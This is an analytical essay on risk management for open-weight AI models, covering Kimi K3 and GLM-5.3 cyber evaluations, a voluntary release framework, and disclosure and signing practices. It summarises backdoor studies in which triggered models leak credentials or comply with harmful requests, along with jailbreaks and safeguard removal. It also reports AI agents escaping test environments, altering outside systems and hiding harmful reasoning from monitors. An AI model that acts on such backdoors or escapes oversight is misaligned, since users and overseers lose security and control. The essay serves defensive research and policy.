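The safety gap is the increase in a model's effective dangerous capability when someone removes its safeguards. Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 10% of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If it complies with 90% after someone removes its safeguards, the figure rises to 0.63, so the gap is 0.56.

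Multiplying the two parts avoids the common mistake of assuming that a model that answers a dangerous question answers it correctly. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, but someone would still have to check whether the answer was correct. The toolkit's multiple-choice questions are also a poor stand-in for laboratory work, and a model that guessed at random among four options would get 25% of them right.

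Dombrowski and colleagues ran the toolkit on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the safety gap grew with size. If that pattern continues, tests of the released version are most misleading for the largest models, which are also the hardest for outsiders to alter. The toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single server with eight high-end chips. K3 is more than nine times that size, and Moonshot published it in a compressed number format that the toolkit's methods for removing safeguards do not support. A well-funded laboratory could write its own software and rent enough machines, but a university group or a small business might not be able to.

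Running K3 unaltered is easier, because other companies host it. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared Moonshot's own service, which had a content filter and the model's reasoning switched on, with a copy of the published weights at another host, which had neither. Moonshot's model card states that K3 always has its reasoning switched on, so the second copy was a form of the model that the documentation does not describe. Being able to test such forms is an advantage of open weights. The results are hard to interpret, though, because the host, the filter and the reasoning all changed together, and any of them could account for a difference between the two copies.

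The dates for K3 also weaken the idea that outsiders learn about risks mainly from the weights:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot offers K3 through its own services | 0 |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI publish their cyber test | 7 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes its technical report and reaches its deadline for releasing the weights | 11 |
| 10 August | Agarwal publishes an audit that includes the weights | 25 |

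The fastest result came before the public could download K3's weights, and a government institute could have tested the model just as quickly if Moonshot had never planned to release them. Agarwal's audit came two weeks after Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, too late for any finding to lead the company to withdraw the model. The 11 days between launch and release were more valuable for testing, but Moonshot had no stated obligation to wait for the results, and seven days gave the institutes time for only a narrow test.

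### What outsiders cannot learn from the weights

Outsiders can learn some facts about a model only from its developer, however long they study it. Training data is the clearest example. NVIDIA offers K3 to its customers and wrote a model card for it, with fields for the amount of text and image data, how Moonshot collected it and how people labelled it. All of these fields are marked "Undisclosed", as are those on the data used for testing. If a chip company that distributes the model cannot fill them in, a small business is unlikely to be able to.

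This matters for security because training data can help explain a model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may be weak at writing exploits because of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If so, K3 might have learned from models that refused to write exploits, and Moonshot or anyone else could perhaps close the gap with suitable training data. If K3 is weak for a deeper reason, closing the gap would be harder. Outsiders can run experiments to find evidence for either explanation, but Moonshot already knows what data it used.

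Outsiders can in principle repeat a developer's internal tests, but they would first have to guess which ones are worth running. For example, K3 succeeded at kernel attacks, but the institutes had only a week and chose other targets. If a developer publishes its results, later testers don't have to guess. The developer can also report tests that found nothing, which outsiders seldom know about and may waste money repeating.

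Near misses leave even less public evidence. If a model tried to leave its test environment during training and an engineer stopped it, the event might appear only in the developer's logs. A later user who saw similar behavior would not know that it had happened before or what had prevented harm.

Outsiders can also measure safeguards that matter less than they seem to. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did. It also found that GLM-5.2 might resist agent hijacking, where someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. CAISI cautioned that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, so the biology result is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The hijacking result is more durable, because a company using GLM-5.2 as an agent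 wants to keep that protection. Developers could make their model cards more useful by distinguishing safeguards that protect the user from safeguards that restrain the user.

### How closed developers compare

Closed developers have disclosed some dangers that open developers mostly leave out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that in 2025 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds. Such a report tells readers which risks worried the developer and how close it thought the model was to them. Moonshot's card for K3 contains no threshold or similar judgment, even though K3 competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on most of the benchmarks in the card. Publishing weights does not explain the difference, since OpenAI released detailed tests with gpt-oss.

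Closed developers' claims are harder to check, however. UK AISI and CAISI could test US models with safeguards off, but an ordinary researcher using a public service cannot. Someone who doubts a result for K3 can get the weights and repeat the test, while for closed models the public often has to trust the developer or the few testers it has given access. Closed developers also need to consider modified versions of their models because, as MacCarthy points out, people can remove safety features from closed models too, through fine-tuning or by training another model on their outputs. A company that sells fine-tuning should therefore publish tests of what customers could train its model to do.

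Closed developers can also disclose security problems late. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 through an API on 9 July 2026. During cybersecurity testing, the model had reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems, according to MacCarthy, but Meta did not disclose this until 5 August. By then, customers had been able to use the model for almost four weeks. They had no access to its weights or Meta's test records, so they could not discover the breach themselves.

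## GLM-5.3: a staged release and a voluntary framework

Z.ai disclosed GLM-5.3's hacking ability two weeks before it released the model's weights. In its announcement on 14 August 2026, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

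Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2's base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The size of the improvement may well have surprised the company, but "emergent" is a misleading word for a skill it trained for. The word could lead other developers to conclude wrongly that ordinary programming practice will give their models the same ability.

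### Who got access, and when

Tse and colleagues, whose framework uses GLM-5.3 as an example, describe a release in three steps. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then opened it to more users and offered it through an API. Finally, it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. MindStudio, a software vendor, gives a different account of the early period, in which Z.ai withheld the weights and full API access but let subscribers to its coding plan use the model. If so, paying customers could use GLM-5.3 while the safety review was still under way.

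Z.ai also set the release date in advance. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on an Italian technology site, quotes the announcement: "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch." That meant about 28 August, and IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that Z.ai released them on schedule. The delay gave security partners a head start, but Z.ai had committed to the date before it had the results of its review. OpenAI, by comparison, took nine months to release GPT-2 in full and reported on what it had learned along the way.

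Z.ai also published GLM-5.3-Flash, which is less than half the size of the full model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, people had already been using Flash under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, before Z.ai confirmed what it was. A follow-up article, noze's *GLM-5.3*, counted 441,348 downloads of Flash by 2 September, compared with 94,403 of the full model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers later had Flash combine two known flaws into a working exploit, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. It is unclear whether Z.ai's partners also tested Flash.

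Flash comes with a standard permissive licence. The full model's licence is almost as permissive, but IlSoftware.it reports that Z.ai requires a security review of companies that host the model for others and have revenue above a certain level. This gives Z.ai some influence over large hosts after release, but none over people who run the model privately.

### What Z.ai published and left out

Z.ai's card gives scores on three cybersecurity tests. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, and the other two measure how well it turns vulnerabilities into attacks.

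| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 (six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench, average progress towards an attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym by less than a point and is well behind both American models at building attacks. The card also describes the time limits, the software Z.ai used and the steps it took to stop the model from cheating, which would help an outsider repeat the tests. Moonshot's card for K3 had nothing comparable on cybersecurity.

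ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so the score of 54.4% does not measure how often GLM-5.3 completed an attack. According to Kumari, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, did so in 56. K3 had completed none in the British and American governments' test a few weeks earlier.

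The GLM-5.3 card contains no results from the two-week safety review, nothing on biology, and no worst-case fine-tuning test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The technical report it cites is about an earlier model, GLM-5. A company considering GLM-5.3 cannot tell from the card what the security partners tested or whether Z.ai changed anything in response to their findings.

Z.ai did tell the press that it had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is built into the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits.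 Without the results of Z.ai's review, outsiders can't tell whether the company knew about this weakness in GLM-5.3 when it published the weights.

Z.ai was more open about flaws in other people's software. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, it launched a site reporting that its GLM models had found vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. IlSoftware.it gives the total as 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, and warns that these are Z.ai's own results. That is about nine per project. Christopher Robinson estimated that each report takes two to eight hours to deal with, so each project would need 18 to 72 hours on average, which is a lot for volunteers to do in two weeks.

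### How the framework works

Concordia AI and Z.ai set out more general rules in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It is voluntary and covers only open-weight models near the frontier in areas where they could cause serious harm. It cites a document dated 14 September from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, so it was finished after the GLM-5.3 release.

The framework asks developers to consider four dimensions of risk together:

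- **Deployment environment:** where the model will run, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, human error and faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society could withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb.

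Tse and colleagues argue that this threshold should be lower for open weights, because a closed developer's controls reduce some of the risk. A skilled team can also share an altered open model with people who couldn't alter it themselves. Developers should therefore judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could fine-tune it to do, and a closed model by how it behaves when customers use it with its safeguards on.

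This seems right, although the threshold should not fall by the same amount for every model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced groups can modify them. They also suggest that thresholds could rise if the open-source community gets better at spotting threats.

After assessing the risk, the developer places the model in one of three zones:

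| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights and documentation, and monitor feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Restrict access or release the model in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable because the model has crossed a red line | Suspend or postpone the release |

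If a developer discovers after publishing the weights that a model belongs in the red zone, it can only help others limit the damage.

The framework recommends publishing detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights. Its most specific recommendation is that the model card disclose whether extended reasoning is switched on, whether safety monitoring covers all of the reasoning or only the final answer, and what risks the monitoring could miss. These disclosures matter because a model could form a harmful plan in its internal reasoning and still give an answer that looks harmless.

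GLM-5.3's model card lists three levels of reasoning effort that users can choose from, with the highest as the default, but does not mention monitoring. Z.ai could have reported how well monitoring worked in its own tests, which would have helped companies that host the model decide what monitoring to install.

### Which zone GLM-5.3 belongs in

Z.ai's card does not assign GLM-5.3 to a zone, so any placement is an inference. Green would be hard to justify from the public evidence, because the risk would have to remain acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. AISI had estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on both exploitation tests. Better defences could offset some of that increase, but the card gives no estimate of how much.

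Yellow fits what Z.ai did in August, when it limited access and delayed the weights, but publishing the weights ended most of those restrictions. Either the safety review had shown that the model was green, or Z.ai considered a two-week delay enough for a yellow model. Readers can't tell which from the framework, because it recommends staged release without specifying what a developer must establish before the final stage. A yellow model could therefore become fully public just because the planned delay had ended.

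Red is harder to assess. Tse and colleagues take their red lines from a companion document by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and checking GLM-5.3 against those lines would probably require results the card does not include.

### Whether the framework makes developers disclose more

No outside body checks whether developers follow the framework. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. Whether GLM-5.3 qualifies depends on the test, since it beat both American models on CyberGym but not on ExploitGym or ExploitBench. They also describe hosting platforms such as Hugging Face as "where oversight actually happens". These platforms can check whether a model card is missing or incomplete, but they have no access to tests the developer never published.

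The framework also sets no numerical thresholds for open-weight models. It recommends a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, so METR's criticism of OpenAI's unclear criteria for gpt-oss applies here too. If a developer decides how to weigh the dimensions after seeing its results, readers can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

Societal resilience is especially easy to interpret generously. Under the framework, a model may be acceptable in a country with strong defences and unacceptable elsewhere, but published weights are available everywhere at once. Tse and colleagues also say open release can increase resilience, because defenders get the model too. Z.ai made a similar argument when it said the world needed an "open shield". Defenders do benefit, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach, but a developer could use this argument to justify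 almost any release.

Z.ai also helped write rules that would apply to its own models, as three of the framework's eight contributors work there. The framework presents the GLM-5.3 release as a good example without giving the results of the safety review. But a framework written with a developer may be more practical, and this one asks for more than Z.ai's card provides. It calls worst-case testing "a necessary step for open-weight release" and says audits of open models require full access to the weights. The framework came later, so Z.ai did not break a promise, but a similar card for its next model will be harder to excuse. The framework would be more useful if it also asked developers to publish the zone they chose and their reasons.

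Tse and colleagues leave out loss-of-control risk, the danger that an AI system acts outside human control. They say there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights worsens this risk, and promise to add it if some appears. This is a weak reason, because even if open and closed models are equally likely to escape human control, only the developer of a closed model can shut it down. The request to disclose how developers monitor reasoning already addresses part of this risk, since it concerns models that hide harmful intentions. It would make sense to ask for the results of tests for such behaviour as well.

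### Other developers' frameworks

Many AI companies have adopted voluntary safety policies since a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a given level of capability. Their effectiveness is largely untested, and companies may not keep to them under pressure.

Such a policy can require little disclosure. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) noted that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, which did not commit it to do so. According to Tse and colleagues, a newer version, Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2, acknowledges that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped. They also cite "A Safe Path to Open Weights", published in July 2026 by the American company Thinking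 Machines Lab, in support of opening access gradually so that developers and defenders can monitor each step. Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3, but the monitoring problem Meta acknowledges begins at the last step, when the weights become public.

Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that one developer could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and within five months Z.ai published the weights of a model that built almost as many complete exploits on the same test.

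## Backdoors and flaws in published models: how they are reported

A model like GLM-5.3 is dangerous because it can help attackers. An altered copy of a model can also endanger the person who runs it, even if the original was harmless. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on 6 October 2026, by adding a backdoor to a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase or a date.

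ProjectDiscovery then ran its copy inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The model handled ordinary requests correctly in all 50 tests and issued the attacker's command in all 50 tests that included the trigger phrase. In the demonstration, Codex leaked the project's stored credentials. The work cost less than $50. Conditions favoured the attack because there were no safeguards between the model and Codex. ProjectDiscovery also sells security testing. Blocking agents from contacting unknown servers might have prevented the theft, but it would not have revealed the backdoor.

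Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, tested a much larger model. The researchers, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, altered 0.019% of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released that August. All the changes were in a component that retrieves stored information while the model runs. The researchers made a separate altered copy for each of two sets of harmful requests, then counted how often the model gave real help:

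| Model | Trigger present | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original | Yes | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered | No | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered | Yes | 47.8% | 64.0% |

In both studies, the researchers, not Alibaba, planted the backdoors, and neither study reports a backdoor in a model as its developer released it. News coverage can make this unclear. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* names DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a model with the kind of memory that BadEngram targets, but the main text of the BadEngram paper reports no test of that model.

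Ordinary testing would miss both backdoors because the tester does not know the trigger and cannot try every possible phrase. Without the trigger, the altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than the original, so it might even have scored better on a safety test. One altered copy also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference a buyer would hardly notice.

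Special scanners do somewhat better. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that searches a model for likely triggers without knowing them beforehand. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and Microsoft does not claim that it catches every kind. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated another backdoor, which required changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that AI agents could spot such changes when asked to look, but that reliable detection required comparing the model with the original weights.

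### How open-source projects handle a vulnerability

A flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, went through coordinated disclosure in 2024. The flaw was in Ollama's own code, and it let an attacker who could reach an exposed server run commands on it.

The first step is a private report, and many projects publish a security contact for this purpose. The security company Wiz reported the flaw in Ollama to the project's maintainers on 5 May 2024.

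The maintainers then triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and which versions have it. Ollama acknowledged Wiz's report on the day it arrived.

A confirmed flaw usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, such as CVE-2024-37032 for the Ollama flaw. Security tools from different vendors can use this number to refer to the same flaw. The CVE record also names the product and the affected versions, so a company can search its computers for them.

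Ollama's maintainers wrote a fix on the day Wiz reported the flaw and released it within three days as version 0.1.34. Wiz waited until 24 June, about seven weeks after its report, to publish a detailed account, which gave users time to update before attackers could read how the flaw worked. Many did not update, and Wiz still found a large number of vulnerable servers on the internet in June.

A public advisory normally tells users what the flaw lets an attacker do, which versions have it and what to install. Some governments also require flaws to be reported to them directly. The EU requires this for exploited vulnerabilities, and China has a vulnerability-reporting rule.

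Open developers can use this whole routine for their software. A program that a company publishes for running its model has versions, a maintainer and a way to distribute fixes. The routine is harder to apply when the flaw is in the model's weights.

### Where the process breaks down for weights

If an outsider added the backdoor to a copy of the model, as in the two Qwen studies, users can delete that copy and download the original. But if someone planted the backdoor during the original training, there may be no clean version.

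Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports an experiment by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. A company that adapts a model to its own clean data should therefore not assume that doing so has removed anything harmful. The developer could train a replacement, but customers would then have to repeat their tests, since new weights can change a model's behaviour in ways that a small software patch usually does not.

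Old copies of a published model also stay in use, and nobody can contact everyone who has them. With ordinary software, the distributor can sometimes contact the people affected. In October 2026, an attacker put a malicious version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a marketplace for editor extensions. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that users of the editor Cursor could download it for about 11 hours. Cursor estimated that at most 5,000 people were affected and planned to contact them directly. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that a new version replaced the malicious one.

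Cursor could do this because it ran the marketplace. Alibaba has no comparable list of people who have an altered Qwen model. They may have downloaded it from a stranger's account or received it from a colleague. Someone may also have compressed that copy, merged it with another model or trained it further, in which case a search for the original file would not find it.

It is often unclear who should receive a report about a derivative. Alibaba did not make the altered copy and cannot correct it. The person who uploaded it may be anonymous, may have inherited the backdoor from another copy, or may be the attacker, in which case a private report would only warn them. After holding a workshop with GitHub on the developer's responsibility for downstream changes, Partnership on AI (2024) described it as a particularly complex question for open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight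 AI Model Risk Management* adds that long supply chains give individual contributors more chances to introduce a backdoor, and that they make it harder to determine who is accountable.

The most useful first contact for a malicious derivative of a model is probably the platform that hosts it, because the platform can take the file down. If the original model also had the flaw, its developer needs to know too. The person reporting it may have to compare the two sets of weights to find out whether it did.

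CVE records are also poorly suited to model weights. A software flaw belongs to particular versions of a product, while a weakness in how language models work may affect hundreds of models from different developers. The security company Promptfoo keeps its own catalogue of model flaws and labels its entry numbers as unofficial. Its entry *Implicit Memory Covert Channel* lists among the affected systems any application that feeds a model's earlier outputs back to it. A company could not search its computers for such applications the way it could for Ollama versions before 0.1.34.

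BadEngram raises a similar problem. It describes the retrieval component as a weak point that needs protection, but the original Qwen model does not misbehave. No altered weights were released, and only reviewers were given access to the evaluation and defence code. The paper's disclosure statement does not mention a report to Alibaba. It is not obvious what Alibaba could have patched, but the company could have warned users to check that component as carefully as the rest of the model.

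### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. If jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities, the developer's security team should receive and assess reports of them. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks when it launched its bug bounty in April 2023, saying they were not separate bugs that it could fix directly. A developer can block one wording of a jailbreak while many similar ones still work.

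The opposing argument is that a jailbreak gets past a protection, as many software vulnerabilities do. Being hard to fix does not make it less serious. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so if one developer ignores it, the others can remain unaware of it.

How much a jailbreak of an open-weight model matters depends on who relies on the model's refusals. Someone who runs the model at home can remove its refusals, so a jailbreak gives them little they could not already get. But when a bank offers its customers a chatbot based on the same model, the customers cannot change the weights, and the bank may depend on the model to refuse certain requests. Developers should therefore accept a report when the flaw lets one person defeat a protection that someone else relies on, even if the wider argument about the word "vulnerability" is never settled.

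Hidden instructions in files that an AI agent reads clearly meet that test, because the attacker and the victim are different people. The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* describes an attack in which an ordinary-looking software project led the agent to give an outsider control of the user's computer. The researchers suggested that agents show what a setup script contains before running it. That fix goes into the agent's software, so the usual routine works even though the model's judgment was part of the problem.

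### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting software's flaw-reporting system for general-purpose AI. The three-part proposal defines flaws to include more than traditional security bugs.

One proposal is for a standard flaw report, with rules for how researchers should behave while testing. A report would identify the system and describe the problem in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. For open weights, it would also need to specify the exact file and how the reporter ran it, because a different host or a compressed copy may behave differently.

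They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour to researchers who follow the rules. Under a safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue a researcher over good-faith testing and, in stronger versions, not to suspend their account. The need is more urgent for closed models, because a researcher who loses access cannot continue testing. Developers cannot take back weights that a researcher has downloaded, but the researcher may still worry about licence terms and computer misuse laws.

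De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, uses "safe harbour" differently, for a proposal to protect developers from liability, or give them grants or tax credits, if they follow good practice on testing, documentation and release. That could encourage an open developer to publish what it knows, but it would not protect an outsider who finds something the developer missed. A law could offer both protections, but it should not excuse a developer from liability for a flaw it knew about and kept secret.

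Longpre and colleagues' third proposal, shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone who may be affected, would help open models most. A coordinating body could notify the developer, the hosting platforms and the makers of major derivatives at the same time, so researchers would not have to find them all. The body would still have to decide how long to keep a report private. A long delay makes sense if a fix is coming, but if the only remedy is to stop using a model, users need to know soon.

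Some of the groups and procedures needed to handle these reports already exist. InfoCom's *Νέα συμμαχία τεχνολογικών ομίλων για την κυβερνοασφάλεια της AI* (2026) describes the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that NVIDIA announced in July 2026 and that builds on the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) work on fixing and disclosing flaws. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, released a framework for responding to AI incidents in 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). Neither the alliance nor the framework entitles outside researchers to an answer from a developer.

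Bounties, or payments for reports, have become common among large closed developers. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics. OpenAI later offered $25,000 for one that defeated GPT-5's biology safeguards. These programmes accept jailbreaks, which OpenAI's first bounty had excluded, but only for narrow targets. OpenAI also required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement, so the public may not learn about the flaws they find.

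OpenAI also provides the clearest example for an open model, a public contest in August 2025 with $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in gpt-oss-20b. It said it would publish a report and a dataset based on confirmed findings. A public contest of this kind suits open weights better than a confidential bounty, because people who run the model can use the results. But the contest lasted only a few weeks, and the weights will remain in use for years. Independent bounties, such as Mozilla's 0DIN for generative AI, could cover models whose developers have no programme of their own.

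Smaller developers would struggle to copy these schemes. Payments attract reports that someone has to check, as volunteer maintainers of open-source software have found. A developer with little money could at least publish a security contact, say what kinds of flaws it wants to hear about, and keep a list of known problems alongside the model card.

### What a signature proves

Knowing where a file came from would solve part of the backdoor problem. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for companies that run open-weight models, announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). According to Help Net Security, they advise these companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming that a file is the one the developer published before testing what it does.

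A digital signature can confirm that a model's files are the ones its publisher released. The publisher calculates a fingerprint for each file, lists the fingerprints in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key. The user calculates the fingerprints again and checks the signature with the publisher's public certificate. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprints no longer match.

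Fogel and colleagues tested their verifier on the full Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model. It accepted the original and rejected a copy with a backdoor. The check has to cover every file that contains learned parameters, because their attack left most of the model unchanged.

A valid signature does not prove that a model is safe. Fogel and colleagues point out that their verifier cannot detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it. An attacker could also sign an altered Qwen model with their own key. The signature would correctly identify the attacker as the signer, so only users who check that the signer is Alibaba would be protected.

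Besides a signature, a provenance record can list which base model a developer started from and what training data they used. These entries are only as reliable as the person who wrote them. A signature shows that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, but a signed statement about training data can still be false.

Even harmless fine-tuning changes a model's fingerprints, so the original developer's signature cannot cover a derivative. Microsoft's security team recommends comparing every derivative with its declared base model. This can help because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while the backdoor that Microsoft demonstrated made large changes in a few places. The comparison would be less informative for a backdoor added through ordinary fine-tuning, because the malicious changes could be mixed with legitimate ones.

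Developers have had a common format for signing models since 2025, when Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* on behalf of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) followed with a broader framework for trust between model developers and users. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its own catalogue. This is useful evidence of adoption, but signing is easier there than on a site where anyone can upload, because NVIDIA controls both the catalogue and the signing.

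Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. This gives developers a commercial reason to sign their releases, because cautious customers may prefer a model that doesn't require such an entry. Signing could also improve disclosure, since an advisory could list the fingerprints of affected files much as a CVE record lists software versions. Such an advisory would miss modified copies but would reach people who still had the original file.

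### What hosting platforms check and display

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, suspicious code in formats that can run programs, and passwords or access keys published by mistake, and it shows the results next to the files. A file with a clean result may still contain a backdoor in its weights, because the scans detect harmful code and such a backdoor is only a pattern of numbers.

Many developers have distributed models in Pickle, a file format that can run commands when someone loads the file. Hugging Face promotes an alternative, Safetensors, which stores the weights without executable code. F5 Labs, a security research group that Help Net Security quotes, still warns against treating a platform's scan as a guarantee.

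Safetensors also does not cover everything that comes with a model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, an earlier study by the BadEngram researchers, examined chat templates, the small programs that arrange a conversation before the model processes it. An attacker can create a backdoor without changing the weights by distributing a model with an altered template. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large-scale validation* reports that the researchers tested 18 models from seven families. This kind of flaw is easier to repair because the user can replace the template and keep the model.

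Platforms do not always remove backdoored models. Hugging Face hosts Origin's *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-BD*, which its uploader clearly labels as a deliberately backdoored research model. Featherless' *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Backdoored* (2026) is a similar research model that a commercial host offers for a fee. Researchers need such models to test scanners, and the labels make them fairly safe to host. But someone could upload the same weights under another name without the label, and a platform would have to compare fingerprints to notice.

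Hugging Face also shows which models derive from which others, based mainly on what uploaders declare. When someone confirms a flaw in a base model, it could use those links to place a warning on every known derivative. For most models, it cannot warn everyone who downloaded them, because downloading doesn't require an account. Some developers require users to log in and share contact details first. This slightly restricts open access but gives the developer a list of people to alert, although the list omits anyone who got the model from someone else.

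Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that on 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing models and reducing the risks found. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, uses Microsoft and NVIDIA's list of risks in a public index that lets users compare the safety of open and closed models. The index could put pressure on developers whose models score badly, but a backdoored model could score well until someone used the trigger.

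NVIDIA, which publishes its own open-weight models, expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It would then own the company that decides which scan results and warnings to show on its competitors' models as well as its own. The arrangement would be easier to trust if the rules for those decisions were published and outside researchers could report flaws in NVIDIA's models to someone other than NVIDIA.

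## Security incidents during development: an open and a closed developer

Scans and signatures reveal little about a model's training and testing, so outsiders mostly depend on the developer's own account. An Alibaba team and OpenAI have each described AI agents doing things on company computers that nobody asked them to do. The Alibaba team published its model, while OpenAI's account concerns models it kept closed.

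### What the ROME team reported

*Let It Flow* (ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, 2025) is the technical report on ROME, an open-source agent model based on Alibaba's Qwen3. Part of ROME's training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the behavior that earns rewards is strengthened. The agent worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments meant to contain its actions.

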